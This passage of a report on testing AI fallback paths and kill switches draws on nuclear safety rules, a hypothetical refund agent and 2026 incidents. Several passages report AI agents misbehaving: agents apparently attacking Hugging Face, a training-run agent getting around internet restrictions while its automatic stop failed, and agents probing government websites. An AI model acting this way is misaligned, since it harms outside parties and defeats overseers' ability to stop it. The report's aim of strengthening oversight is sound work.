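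These valves can go months or years between tests because they rarely fail. An AI operator that copies the valves' yearly test does so without the reliability that justifies it. AWS recommends testing agents at least monthly, which is closer to the last column, though it doesn't derive that interval from a failure rate.

### Tests triggered by change

The formula assumes that failures arise at a constant rate, like random hardware faults. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls this a useful approximation for hardware. The assumption fits a fallback path less well, because software doesn't wear out and usually breaks when something around it changes. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the IEC measure is mainly oriented towards hardware, and models software with a fixed probability of failure each time it is needed. A fixed probability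 doesn't fit a fallback path either, because the chance of failure jumps after a bad change.

As a result, the date of a test can matter more than how often it runs. Suppose the shop updates its agent once a month, and each update has a 1 in 24 chance of breaking the kill switch, which again gives one failure every two years. If the shop runs its monthly test just before each update, a broken switch stays broken for almost a month, and the average unavailability is about 4%. If it runs the same test the day after each update, average unavailability falls to about 0.14%. Testing on a copy before the update goes live would be better still.

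Process safety already requires tests after changes. Clause 17 of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) requires operators to analyse how a change to a safety system could affect safety before they make it. They must also record tests showing that the modified system works and that the change hasn't damaged the unmodified parts. Testing the unmodified parts matters for AI fallbacks, which often break after changes to the main path. The standard also calls for operators to review changes elsewhere in the plant that could make emergencies more frequent. For the shop, giving the agent a new payment tool would be such a change.

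The shop could use a list like this:

| Change | Test it should trigger |
|---|---|
| New model version or provider | Staged failure of model A, and a stop drill that checks every model the program can call |
| Edited prompt or tool | The same set of test conversations on models A and B |
| Replaced key or changed permission | One live call to model B, and one attempt to use a revoked test credential |
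| New agent, or more copies of an existing one | A stop drill for the whole group |
| New duty manager | A drill in which that person gives the stop order |
| Part of a standby path under repair | A test with that part missing, as the London power cut showed |

Some changes happen outside the company. Pan recommends an alarm that lists every affected fallback whenever a provider changes its interface, error format or model version. He also suggests running the fallback on a fixed set of test questions and comparing its scores over time. A drop of 15 points would indicate that something the fallback depends on has changed, even if the provider announced nothing.

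Scheduled tests are still needed to catch failures caused by changes that nobody notices. Suppose 50 changes a year could break the shop's switch, each with a 1% chance. The shop makes 40 of them and tests immediately after each one. Providers make the other ten silently, causing one hidden failure every ten years on average. Adding a monthly test leaves the switch broken 0.4% of the time, compared with 2.1% with monthly tests alone. But testing after each of the shop's changes adds 40 tests a year, so most of them have to be automatic.

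### Fixed dates or surprise

A fixed schedule is useful mainly because anyone can see when a test is missing. This matters because most tests pass, which makes them easy to postpone. If a hidden failure occurs once every two years on average, the shop would pass about 23 monthly tests before failing one. By then, a busy manager may well have decided that the tests are a waste of time. Fixed dates also let the shop warn model B's provider about a load test and avoid its own busiest days.

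But people can prepare for a known date. An engineer may renew an old key the evening before, or the most experienced manager may swap shifts to be on duty. The drill then shows how the shop performs when it is prepared, and can miss problems such as a manager not knowing where the stop flag is.

An unannounced drill can reveal those faults, but staff may neglect a real problem to deal with the staged one, or dismiss a real alarm as another drill. At least one person outside the drill should know about it and be able to end it immediately. A missed drill will also go unnoticed unless someone knows when it was due.

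Irregular dates also leave some long gaps. If the shop held drills at completely random times, averaging one a month, its switch would be broken about 4% of the time, compared with 2.1% for evenly spaced drills. If it instead picked one random day in each calendar month, the figure would be only 2.4%.

The shop can combine a fixed schedule with surprise by committing to one drill a month and having someone outside the support team pick the date at random. An auditor can then check that each month had its drill, while the duty manager can't prepare for a particular day. Automatic tests don't need surprise because a program doesn't prepare for them, although the engineers who maintain it might. Load tests and full stops should stay on announced dates, since surprise would mostly affect customers and the provider.

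## What have real outages and shutdowns shown?

A drill shows how a standby path handles a problem the team anticipated. In 2025 and 2026, several outages and shutdowns exposed AI companies and their customers to problems they had not planned for, and some left public records with precise times. Customers needed a fallback path when a model failed or was withdrawn, and developers sometimes needed a way to stop their own systems.

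### A model withdrawn by order

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) relays Axios reporting that US officials contacted the company at 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, cited a national security threat and gave it 90 minutes to remove Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic asked what the threat was and began withdrawing the models only after a formal letter arrived late that afternoon. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

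| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Officials contact Anthropic |
| 5:21 pm | The letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that it is revoking access in all regions |
| By 9:59 pm | Requests to both models return an error |
| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify, a web hosting company, reports that requests to Fable 5 through its gateway are failing |
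| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the time of the letter, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates of the return. Copies of the two evening notices survive in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The 9:59 pm entry is less certain because it comes from aicentral's *Grounded*, a newsletter that gives the wrong weekdays for the launch and the order.

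The kill switch worked, but it is hard to say how fast. If Anthropic decided to comply the moment it received the letter, its own service took at most 4 hours and 38 minutes to stop. It may have taken far less, since the notice could have gone up after the cut-off. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the models disappeared within the 90 minutes, which conflicts with the Axios account of a withdrawal that began after the letter. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the time of either model's last answer.

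Refusing every request for one model probably takes minutes. Reading the letter, agreeing on what it covered and telling the other companies that sold access would have taken longer. Anthropic could not cut off all access alone, because customers also reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and it had to ask AWS to cut off customers on its cloud. A drill would time all of these steps if it started with a letter and ended when the last reseller refused a request. Starting with an engineer at the controls would leave out the time spent reading the letter and agreeing on what it covers.

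### An order narrower than the switch

Officials had first told Anthropic to remove both models altogether, but the formal letter applied only to foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic restored it for them while everyone else waited. Anthropic evidently knew which organisation an account belonged to but not the nationality of the person using it.

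An operator can find this kind of gap without stopping the live system. The refund shop could list the groups that a court, a regulator or its payment provider might name, such as customers in one country, customers under 18 or refunds to one brand of card. For each group, an engineer could try in the test tenant to stop the agent for that group only. If that is impossible, the shop knows in advance that it would have to use a larger stop and that the web form would have to handle every customer.

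Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about whether the order was justified. The company called the reported bypass of its safeguards narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. The dispute matters little for a test plan, because operators may have to obey a stop order even if they think it is mistaken. At least one drill should therefore involve an order that the duty manager would want to dispute.

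### What customers could fall back to

Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had an obvious substitute. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its programming assistant, and kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. People choosing from a menu could switch in seconds, but a program could switch only if its developers had anticipated the specific refusal it received.

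According to aicentral, Anthropic's servers answered requests for the withdrawn models with error 404, "not found", and a pointer to Opus 4.8. On the web, codes in the 400s normally mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s a problem with the server. Engineers therefore often write fallbacks that start on a 500 or on "too many requests", and treat a 404 as a bug in their own program. Such a program would have reported an error to every customer even though a working model was available. The staged "withdrawn model" in the refund shop's list of failures tests for this, provided that the injector sends the same code as the provider. That code is not always 404. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, about a suspension that the company attributed to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, gives it as 410, "gone".

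Other programs would have recognised the failure and retried. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch* (tokenmixai, 2026) shows a typical loop that tries the model five times, pausing for one second after the first failure and doubling the pause after each further one. This is sensible during a brief fault, but if the model has been withdrawn, each request waits 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 seconds and still fails. At the refund shop's peak of 300 requests a minute, about 155 customers would be waiting at any moment. The post, by an employee of a company that sells access to several models, recommends marking the model as disabled and sending its work elsewhere until someone has checked that it is back.

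Not all gateways protected their customers. LLM Gateway says that its automatic routing skips the suspended model, but requests that name the model directly get the error. At Netlify, requests to Fable 5 failed, according to the notice copied in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). That notice went up more than seven hours after Anthropic's. Naming an exact model protects an operator against silent changes but also removes the automatic substitute. The refund shop can avoid this problem by naming an exact model at each step of its chain, so that requests go to a known model B if model A is unavailable.

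A substitute model may also come with different terms. Fable 5 required customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and the other Claude models in Copilot did not. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore causes no data retention problem, but a hospital that used Opus with Fable 5 as its standby could have broken a promise to its patients without seeing an error. Technical tests don't catch this, so someone has to read the contracts for both models.

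Then the substitute became unreliable too. On 23 June, eleven days into the suspension, errors rose across several Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026), affecting Anthropic's chat service, its programming tools and the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Customers who had switched from one Claude model to another were protected against the loss of Fable 5 but not against problems at Anthropic. Their systems would have passed a test that disabled a single model, so they needed a test that blocked every Anthropic model.

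### Returning to a changed model

Fable 5's return on 1 July tested customers' failback, though many may not have noticed. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that it had automatically moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. The agents stayed on that model after Fable 5 returned unless someone switched them.

There is a good case for leaving that decision to a person. At the prices tokenmixai gives, a task costs twice as much on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so an automatic return would have suddenly doubled the bill. But without one, a customer who had chosen Fable 5 for difficult work could have used the weaker model for months. The post suggests recording which model a program requested and which one was used. With that record, the refund shop could send a reminder whenever the two have differed for more than a day.

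Fable 5 returned with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. tokenmixai advises restoring the model once the provider's status page shows it is working and a live test call succeeds. Both checks would have passed on 1 July, even for a customer whose ordinary work now triggered the classifier. A fixed set of test questions, run before the withdrawal and again after the return, would have shown the difference.

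Anthropic restored access to the model through its own products first and promised to restore it on the big cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Customers who bought access through AWS therefore needed their fallback for longer than they would have expected from the headlines.

Pan's advice to rehearse for longer than the provider's longest past outage would lead to a test of several hours. This suspension lasted about 18 days. A support team can clear a growing queue with overtime for an evening, but probably not for two and a half weeks. NDTV quotes Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs an Indian software company, as saying that firms that have redesigned whole processes around an AI model lose the process along with the model. An 18-day test is impractical, but a shop can run a one-day test and use the results to calculate how many people it would need in the third week.

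### Outages that fail only some requests

Ordinary outages are shorter and often incomplete. Google's cloud outage of June 2025 kept its service for running AI models down for about seven and a half hours, and the Gemini fault of February 2026 lasted almost two. In July 2026, the restored Fable 5 had at least three troubled days within a week:

| Date | What went wrong | Duration | What customers needed |
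|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Some requests to Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot failed | 4 h 31 min | Another model, for some of the time |
| 17 July | Users could not select Fable 5 | 1 h 11 min | Another model, although Fable 5 itself worked |
| 21 July | Errors rose on Fable 5 across Anthropic's own services | 48 min | Another model |

During the 16 July outage, people could switch to another model or Copilot's "Auto" setting, but the difficulty was knowing when to do so. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an error rate that averaged 1.4% and peaked at 30.85%. If traffic was steady and all the errors came at the peak rate, the bad period lasted only about 12 of the outage's 271 minutes. A circuit breaker based on the last five minutes would have tripped, while one based on the average of the whole outage would not have.

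For an agent that makes several model calls per request, the peak error rate understates how many requests were affected. Suppose each request takes four calls and the calls fail independently. At an error rate of 1.4%, about 5% of requests hit at least one error. At 30.85%, about 77% do, and even if the program retries each failed call once, a third of requests still can't finish. Teams that test only a complete outage miss this middle range, in which the model answers often enough to seem available but most tasks fail.

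The 17 July fault was in the billing rules, which wrongly required users to buy credits before they could select Fable 5, according to the notice copied by Pingoru (2026). Anthropic applied a fix 16 minutes after its first notice but warned that some users would have to restart their programs before it took effect. A health check that sent Fable 5 a question from a well-funded engineering account would probably have passed throughout. The refund shop should therefore make its live test calls using the agent's account and payment arrangements.

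Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) records that on 21 July the company was investigating at 11:19 UTC, had identified the problem by 11:28, had applied a fix by 11:47 and closed the incident at 12:07. These times show how fast Anthropic repaired its service, counted from its first notice, not from the first failed request. Customers can use such a report to decide how long their fallback has to last. Nine days later, Copilot users again had trouble with Fable 5 because of an upstream provider, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026). A fallback path that customers last needed on 21 July therefore had little time to deteriorate.

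### When every car asks for help at once

Waymo's driverless taxis had a fallback that depended on people. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm before they cross. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said in a blog post a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting in the road for an answer. Waymo paused the service and resumed it the next day.

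The path existed and had worked many times, one car at a time. An invented example shows how abruptly it can fail. Suppose ten people answer requests from a fleet of 1,000 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request every 100 minutes, which adds up to ten a minute and leaves half the team idle. In a power cut each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving. The fleet would produce 200 requests a minute if it kept moving, but cars stand still while they wait for an answer. The fleet settles with about 100 cars driving, which produce the 20 requests a minute that the team can answer, and the other 900 waiting.

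A failure staged for 1% of the fleet would have affected ten cars, and the team would have answered them immediately. Waymo could have found the weakness without involving any cars, by sending its staff a realistic surge of simulated requests or by doing the calculation above with its own figures. Afterwards, it announced that it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, which usually costs less than adding people to answer them when surges are rare and very large.

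The refund shop's web form has the same weakness. The staff behind it handle the unusual cases that the agent passes on, which normally arrive one at a time. If a parcel company loses a lorry, hundreds of customers may write in with the same unusual case within an hour and overload the manual queue, even though both models are working.

### Noticing and stopping

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed a kill switch for its own agents. OpenAI's technical report and METR's review, both published that August, date the activity to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and then began to contain them.

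The time to notice was therefore about nine days from the first activity, and the time to stop began only after that. Cutting the stop from one hour to 35 seconds would have saved less than half a per cent of the total, since nine days is 216 hours. The attack had ended a week before the discovery, so no stop order given on 20 July could have prevented any of it, though containment could still protect against a repetition.

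A stop drill could not have revealed this delay, because it starts when someone decides to stop the system. A drill that starts with a simulated harm might have revealed it. In such a drill, the organiser lets a test agent do something forbidden but harmless to another team's system, tells nobody, and waits to see who notices and how. If the other team raises the first warning, the operator's own monitoring has failed, even if the switch then works quickly.

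Outsiders also need to be able to reach the agent's owner. A victim sees traffic from unfamiliar machines and may not know whose agents are sending it. The refund shop could test its own contact route by having a friend at another company report a misbehaving agent through the public contact form and timing how long the report takes to reach the duty manager.

OpenAI noticed a problem much sooner in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the run. This is probably the run that staff had to shut down by hand after about two and a half hours because the automatic stop had not worked. The delay came between the alert and the stop. A drill with a real alert and a test run might well have exposed both the failed automation and the confusion over whether to intervene.

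By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a larger pause, covering all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use that let them operate tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites, so the September run may not have been the only reason for it.

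Up to five days passed between the stop of one run and the announcement of the general pause. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone was slow, because stopping one run that has misbehaved is an easy decision, while stopping every comparable project is expensive and requires an argument about what counts as comparable. OpenAI's wording defined tool use broadly, and much of the press reported simply a pause in training. Someone on duty at the company would have needed a more exact list to know which jobs to end. An operator can rehearse this part of a full stop as often as it likes by writing the list in advance and checking it against what is running. OpenAI hasn't said when the last affected job ended, so the pause shows that the company was willing to stop a large amount of work, but not how quickly it can do so.

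### What the developers publish about their own tests

All these cases come from real events, because the large developers publish little about rehearsals. Anthropic's two posts about Fable 5 explain the order, the safeguards and the return in detail, but neither mentions a shutdown drill. The company promises to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming the most severe kind of bypass, and to set up a team that watches the main reporting channels around the clock. This monitoring would help it notice bypasses sooner, but the plan has no results yet.

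OpenAI has published no independent results to support its 35-second maximum for Control Room. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* considers models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down, but it reports no timed test of the company's own switch. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's critical level of risk if the company can't reduce that risk, but it doesn't report a rehearsal either.

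None of these documents contains the results of a shutdown or rollback drill. The companies may well hold drills and keep the results private. They have some reason to, since a detailed account of how a stop works could help someone evade or trigger it. But they could publish a few figures without revealing much. For example, Anthropic could say when Fable 5 gave its last answer on 12 June through each cloud platform that sold it, so that customers could judge how fast a withdrawal reaches them.

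## What follows when a test fails?

When a test fails, engineers know that the standby path is broken, but not when it broke. If the refund shop's kill switch passed on 1 June and failed on 1 July, the agent may have run without a working switch for anything from a few minutes to a month. On average, a rare fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, which here is about 15 days. Perhaps nobody needed the switch in that time, but the shop was running a risk it didn't know about.

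### How long the path was broken

Investigators can often use records to find the date the fault began, instead of relying on the average. If the shop's log shows that an administrator changed the agent's permissions on 9 June, and that change blocks the stop order, the switch was broken for 22 days. The fault may even be older than the last passed test, if that test could not have revealed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an example in its guidance on incident reports. A monthly test showed that a standby component didn't work. Technicians had assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier, and their test after the work was not good enough to catch the mistake, so the component had been useless since then.

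Slow results have the same effect. In another of the NRC's examples, a plant sends samples from the control room's emergency air filters to a laboratory and learns 20 days later that one set has failed. The NRC counts those filters as out of action for at least 20 days. The refund shop is in a similar position if it stages a failure on the 1st and reviewers don't read model B's answers until the 20th.

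When there is no firm evidence that a fault began earlier, the NRC tells plants to assume it began when a timely test found it, which means they don't have to report every routine repair. But this assumption gives the shortest possible estimate of how long the fault lasted, so the shop shouldn't use it to review past events. It should assume the switch had been broken since it last passed a test that would have caught the fault, and check whether anyone gave a stop order in that period and what the agent did next.

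### Related systems and the second try

A fault in one mechanism makes a fault in similar ones more likely. In the earlier example, 10% of hidden failures disabled both the stop flag and the revocation of credentials. The chance that revocation is broken is about 2% on an ordinary day, but rises to about 12% once the flag has failed its test. The duty manager then has to rely on revocation when it is more likely to be broken, so someone should test it the same day. The same goes for any other agent that uses the same flag service.

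A passing retest doesn't show that the fault is gone. Suppose three servers hold copies of the stop flag and one has stopped updating. The drill fails only when the agent reads from that server, which happens a third of the time. Three retests in a row would all pass 30% of the time, and the team would need eight straight passes to bring that chance below 5%. Reading the three copies directly would reveal the fault at once. Until the team can explain why the first test failed, it should treat the switch as broken.

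### A failed diesel generator

Nuclear plants have detailed rules for what follows a failed test. A reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps even after it shuts down. The power normally comes from the grid, and diesel generators take over if the grid fails. The numbers below come from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for plants designed by Westinghouse, in Revision 5 of September 2021, which the NRC lists as the approved edition. Each plant adapts this template, so some of the numbers vary.

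While the reactor runs, the plant must have two grid connections and two diesel generators, all *operable*. A diesel is operable only if it and everything it relies on, including its controls, cooling and lubrication, can do their jobs. About once a month, staff start each diesel and run it under load for at least an hour. A diesel that fails this test counts as inoperable, even if it is probably fine, and the plant no longer meets its operating condition. The same applies if staff discover the fault between tests.

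The clock starts when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the condition is not met. With one diesel out, it runs like this:

| Time limit | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Check that the grid connections are available |
| 24 hours | Show that the other diesel doesn't share the fault, or start it to find out |
| 72 hours | Repair the failed diesel |
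| 78 hours, if it is still out | Have the reactor in hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped |
| 84 hours | Have the reactor in hot shutdown, at a lower temperature |

Some plants may replace the 72 hours with a limit calculated from their current risk. The limits are shorter when more than one power source is out. If one diesel and one grid connection are out, the plant has 12 hours to restore either. If both diesels are out, it has two hours to restore one. If three of the four sources are out, it must begin preparing to shut down within an hour.

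Nuclear plants normally have to survive any single failure without losing a safety function, and with one diesel generator out they might not. The NRC calls the time allowed for repairs "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion". According to an NRC guide on power sources, this time is useful even when the repair can't be made, because grid managers can raise output at other plants before the reactor goes offline or put off the shutdown until demand is lower.

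Staff check the other diesel because both may have the same fault. One plant's specifications, published by the NRC, call for this investigation no matter how briefly the first diesel was out. If the second has the same fault, operators declare both inoperable. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force (2011), an industry group, the original edition of the standard rules required staff to finish the check even if the first diesel was already working again.

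The rules can take effect within hours. In another example from the NRC's reporting guidance, a battery charger failed its test while the reactor was at full power. Staff had two hours to repair it, ran out of time and began shutting the reactor down. They found the cause, fixed it, retested the charger and stopped the shutdown at 96% power.

### When nobody ran the test

A missed test is weaker evidence of a fault than a failed one. If the shop's switch develops a hidden failure every two years on average, the chance that it is broken a month after a pass is about 4%. If the shop skips a drill, the chance grows to about 8% by the end of the second month. That increase usually doesn't justify shutting down the agent.

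The NRC therefore treats missed tests separately. Staff may exceed every test interval by 25%, so a test due every 31 days may be run after almost 39. If they discover that they missed even this deadline, they have 24 hours or one more full interval, whichever is longer, to run the test before they must declare the equipment inoperable. They may use this delay only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must assess the risk if the delay lasts more than a day. If the equipment fails the late test, or the delay runs out, the usual time limit for repairs starts immediately.

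That could leave a monthly test undone for more than two months, which would be too long for an AI agent that changes every few weeks. The condition about expecting a pass is more useful. If the shop has changed the agent's payment tool since the last drill, it has no good reason to expect a pass and should run the missed drill the same day.

People can also come to use a grace period routinely. *Missed Surveillance Requirements* (Davis, 2000), an industry proposal to revise this rule, said the grace period was not meant to permit skipping tests on purpose, and that plants would put every missed test through their system for correcting problems. The shop could likewise record who missed the drill and why, and treat two misses in a row as a failure.

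### What the refund shop should do

Guidance for AI agents has little to compare with this. AWS tells teams to block a release when a test fails and to track problems until someone fixes them, but it sets no deadline and no limits for the version already serving customers. Tsipursky wants a repair before an agent gets any further permissions. The nuclear rules are similar on that point, since operators can't use a risk assessment to justify starting up a reactor with a diesel out. But the refund agent already has its permissions, and it is paying out $800 a minute when the drill fails. The shop could respond like this:

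1. **Rule out a faulty test.** The team has an hour to find out whether the injector failed or the observer checked the wrong account. It has to identify the mistake. If it can't, the result stands.
2. **Declare the path unavailable.** A named person records the time and tells every duty manager which stop no longer works and what to use instead.
3. **Reduce what the agent may do.** The shop lowers the refund limit, or has staff approve refunds.
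4. **Start the repair clock.** The same person writes down when it ends. Within a day, engineers test everything that might share the fault.
5. **Stop if time runs out.** The shop takes away the agent's payment tool or shuts the agent down, preferably at a quiet hour with extra staff on the web form.
6. **Retest from end to end.** The team repeats the whole drill, from the manager's decision to the bank statement, and only then restores the agent's limits.

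The limits in step 3 must not depend on the mechanism that failed. If the program ignores the stop flag, it may also ignore a lower refund limit stored in the same place, so the shop should ask its payment provider to enforce the limit. With a cap of $100 a minute, an agent that goes wrong and takes 30 minutes to stop would lose the shop $3,000 instead of $24,000. But the agent normally pays 20 refunds a minute at $40 each, so staff would have to handle 17 or 18 of them every minute. At 30 seconds per refund, that takes nine people. A cheaper option is to have the provider hold every refund for an hour. Customers will hardly notice the delay, and it gives the manager time to cancel bad refunds. The team should first check that cancelling works.

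The agent should keep its reduced limits during the final retest. A comparable NRC exception lets operators return a failed component to service, under controlled conditions, solely to test it.

### Why a failed kill switch is usually more urgent

If model B fails its test, model A still serves customers and the manager can still stop the agent. The shop has lost its protection against an outage of model A. Such an outage would be unpleasant but obvious, and it would end when A came back. If the kill switch fails, a misbehaving agent keeps doing damage until someone finds another way to stop it, and nobody knows how long that will take.

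The nuclear rules make a similar distinction. A reactor's kill switch is its control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they drop into the core. If a single rod is inoperable, operators do not get 72 hours for repairs. They have one hour to confirm that the reactor can still shut down safely, or to start adding boron to make sure it can, and six hours to have it in hot standby. The rule is this strict even though the plant's calculations already assume that the most effective rod gets stuck, which means one bad rod should not prevent a shutdown.

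Stopping the service is also a strange response to a failed fallback. If the shop shut down a healthy agent because model B was broken, it would cause the outage that model B was there to prevent. A diesel generator is a fallback too, but its repair clock ends in a shutdown because losing all power threatens the reactor's cooling as well as its output. The shop could instead freeze all other work on the agent until the engineers have repaired model B, and rent capacity from another provider in the meantime.

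A failed fallback is more urgent than a failed kill switch where losing the service would hurt people more than a misbehaving model would. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort incoming emergency calls, and a nurse reviews each decision. The nurse can still overrule the system if the kill switch fails, but if the fallback fails because too few people are trained to sort calls by hand, people could die during an outage. Switching the system off wouldn't make callers safer, so the hospital should call in extra staff immediately.

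A broken fallback can also disable a kill switch in practice, because a manager who knows the web form is down will probably hesitate to stop the agent. A failed test of the last remaining fallback is therefore nearly as serious as a failed stop drill.

A nuclear reactor in cold shutdown still needs one working diesel generator. If that generator fails, the plant has no safer state to move to, so the NRC requires operators to stop moving recently used fuel and start restoring the generator immediately. A hospital could likewise postpone every risky change to its call system until the fallback works again.

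### Is it worth stopping a useful service?

The obvious objection is that the agent was working correctly when the drill failed, and shutting it down will certainly harm customers in order to prevent a harm that may never happen.

A rough calculation strongly supports the objection. Suppose running without the agent costs the shop $20,000 a day in wages and lost sales. If the shop needs the kill switch once a year and a failed stop costs $24,000, running the agent for a day without a working switch costs 24,000 / 365, or about $66, on average. Stopping the agent at once would save money only if a failed stop cost more than $7.3 million. A failed stop will never cost that much with a refund agent that has a spending cap, but it might with an agent that sets prices for the whole shop or orders stock from suppliers.

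The calculation works only if the shop knows how much a failed stop would cost. The $24,000 figure assumed that somebody would halt the agent by other means after 30 minutes. If those means share the fault, or the trouble starts on a Saturday night, the loss could be many times larger. Even then, the calculation rarely justifies an instant shutdown. It supports immediate limits on the agent and a deadline for fixing the switch, because the limits cut most of the possible loss for little money and the deadline keeps a one-day risk from lasting a year. Without a deadline, the shop will usually postpone fixing a broken switch on a healthy agent to do work that customers are asking for.

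The response can also be proportionate to the fault. A diesel generator should have about seven days of fuel in store. If it has between six and seven, the NRC gives the plant 48 hours to top up the tank. If it has less than six, operators must declare the diesel inoperable at once. The shop could grade its kill switch in a similar way (these figures are suggestions, not a standard):

| Result of the stop drill | Limit at once | Repair clock | When the clock runs out |
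|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, but takes four minutes instead of three | None | Two weeks | Staff approve refunds above $100 |
| The flag fails, revoking credentials works | The payment provider caps refunds | Three days | The agent loses its payment tool |
| Both fail | The payment provider blocks the agent's account | One day | The shop shuts down the agent's servers |

Sometimes the deadline will be wrong for a particular case, and someone has to be able to change it. In one example from the NRC's records, a plant normally had seven days to restore a diesel generator. A temporary note allowed 14, but only if the sole reason was that staff had drained a fuel tank to clean and coat it, and only while the fuel in a smaller tank stayed above the alarm level. A waiver at the shop should likewise state its reason, the new limit and the condition that would end it. It should also name the person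 who granted it, who shouldn't be responsible for the agent's sales.

Emergencies need a wider exception. The NRC lets plants depart from their rules when they must act immediately to protect people and no permitted action would clearly protect them as well, but the plants must report it. The hospital would need a similar exception to keep its call system running after a repair deadline had passed.

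Repair clocks can also restart without anyone granting a waiver. If an engineer fixes the stop flag on day three and another part of the switch fails on day four, the shop gets three more days, and this could go on for weeks. The plant with the drained fuel tank had a second limit of 14 days in total, counted from when it first failed to meet its condition. The Technical Specifications Task Force (2005) proposed changes to such overall limits, and the current diesel rule has none. The shop should keep an overall limit, because its agent changes more often than a generator does and so has more chances to break in a new way.

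### The temptation to run easy tests

If a failed drill can take the agent offline, the people who run drills have a reason to make them easy. They can test one worker instead of thirty or pick a quiet hour. They can also argue for days about whether the test was valid, since the deadline only starts running when somebody declares a failure. This objection is more serious than the cost, because a drill that can't fail gives the organization false confidence, which is worse than having no drill.

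Written test conditions limit staff's choice of how to test, so they can't replace a hard test with an easy one. In the NRC's monthly test, operators may warm up a diesel and accelerate it gently, which is easier on the engine. But about every six months, the diesel has to reach working voltage within ten seconds, and typically every 18 months it has to run for 24 hours. The shop could likewise specify that every third drill includes all 30 workers and starts from a customer complaint.

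The rules about blame matter at least as much. Under the NRC's reporting rules, a plant that finds a fault in a timely test and fixes it within the allowed time normally doesn't have to report it as a breach of its specifications. If the test was late, the NRC assumes that the fault began on the day the test was due, which may make it a reportable breach. Plants therefore have an incentive to test on time. The shop can create the same incentive by never counting a failed drill against the team that ran it, while counting late drills and faults that customers discover first. An engineer who reports that her own release broke the switch should get help with the repair and no mark on her record.

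Honest teams may also run tests that are too easy without noticing. The NRC (2026) tells its inspectors to check whether a plant's tests provide "objective evidence" that important equipment can still do its job. Tsipursky suggests that outside evaluators do something similar for AI agents. A company with many agents can also check its own failure rate. If each kill switch develops a hidden failure once every two years on average, thirty switches tested monthly should produce about 15 failed drills a year. If the company has recorded none, its switches may be far more reliable than that, but an outsider should watch the next drill before anyone accepts that explanation.

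## What do laws, standards and regulators require?

A nuclear plant's licence sets a deadline for repairing a broken diesel generator, and the plant must shut down its reactor if it misses that deadline. AI operators rarely face requirements this specific. Some rules only require a stop or fallback mechanism to exist. Stronger ones require the operator to test it, and a few proposals would require the operator to prove to an outsider that it works. If the refund shop were only required to have a kill switch, the switch could break in week six without the shop or its regulator noticing.

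### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies in the United States to maintain a "technical capability" to stop their systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would enforce it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A company would have to be able to:

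- stop inference of the model
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill doesn't define "shut down", and the list omits queued payments, delegated tasks and credentials. If model A's provider took all four steps, it would have complied in full. But the refund shop's program would still hold its payment credentials and could switch to model B to continue issuing the forbidden refunds.

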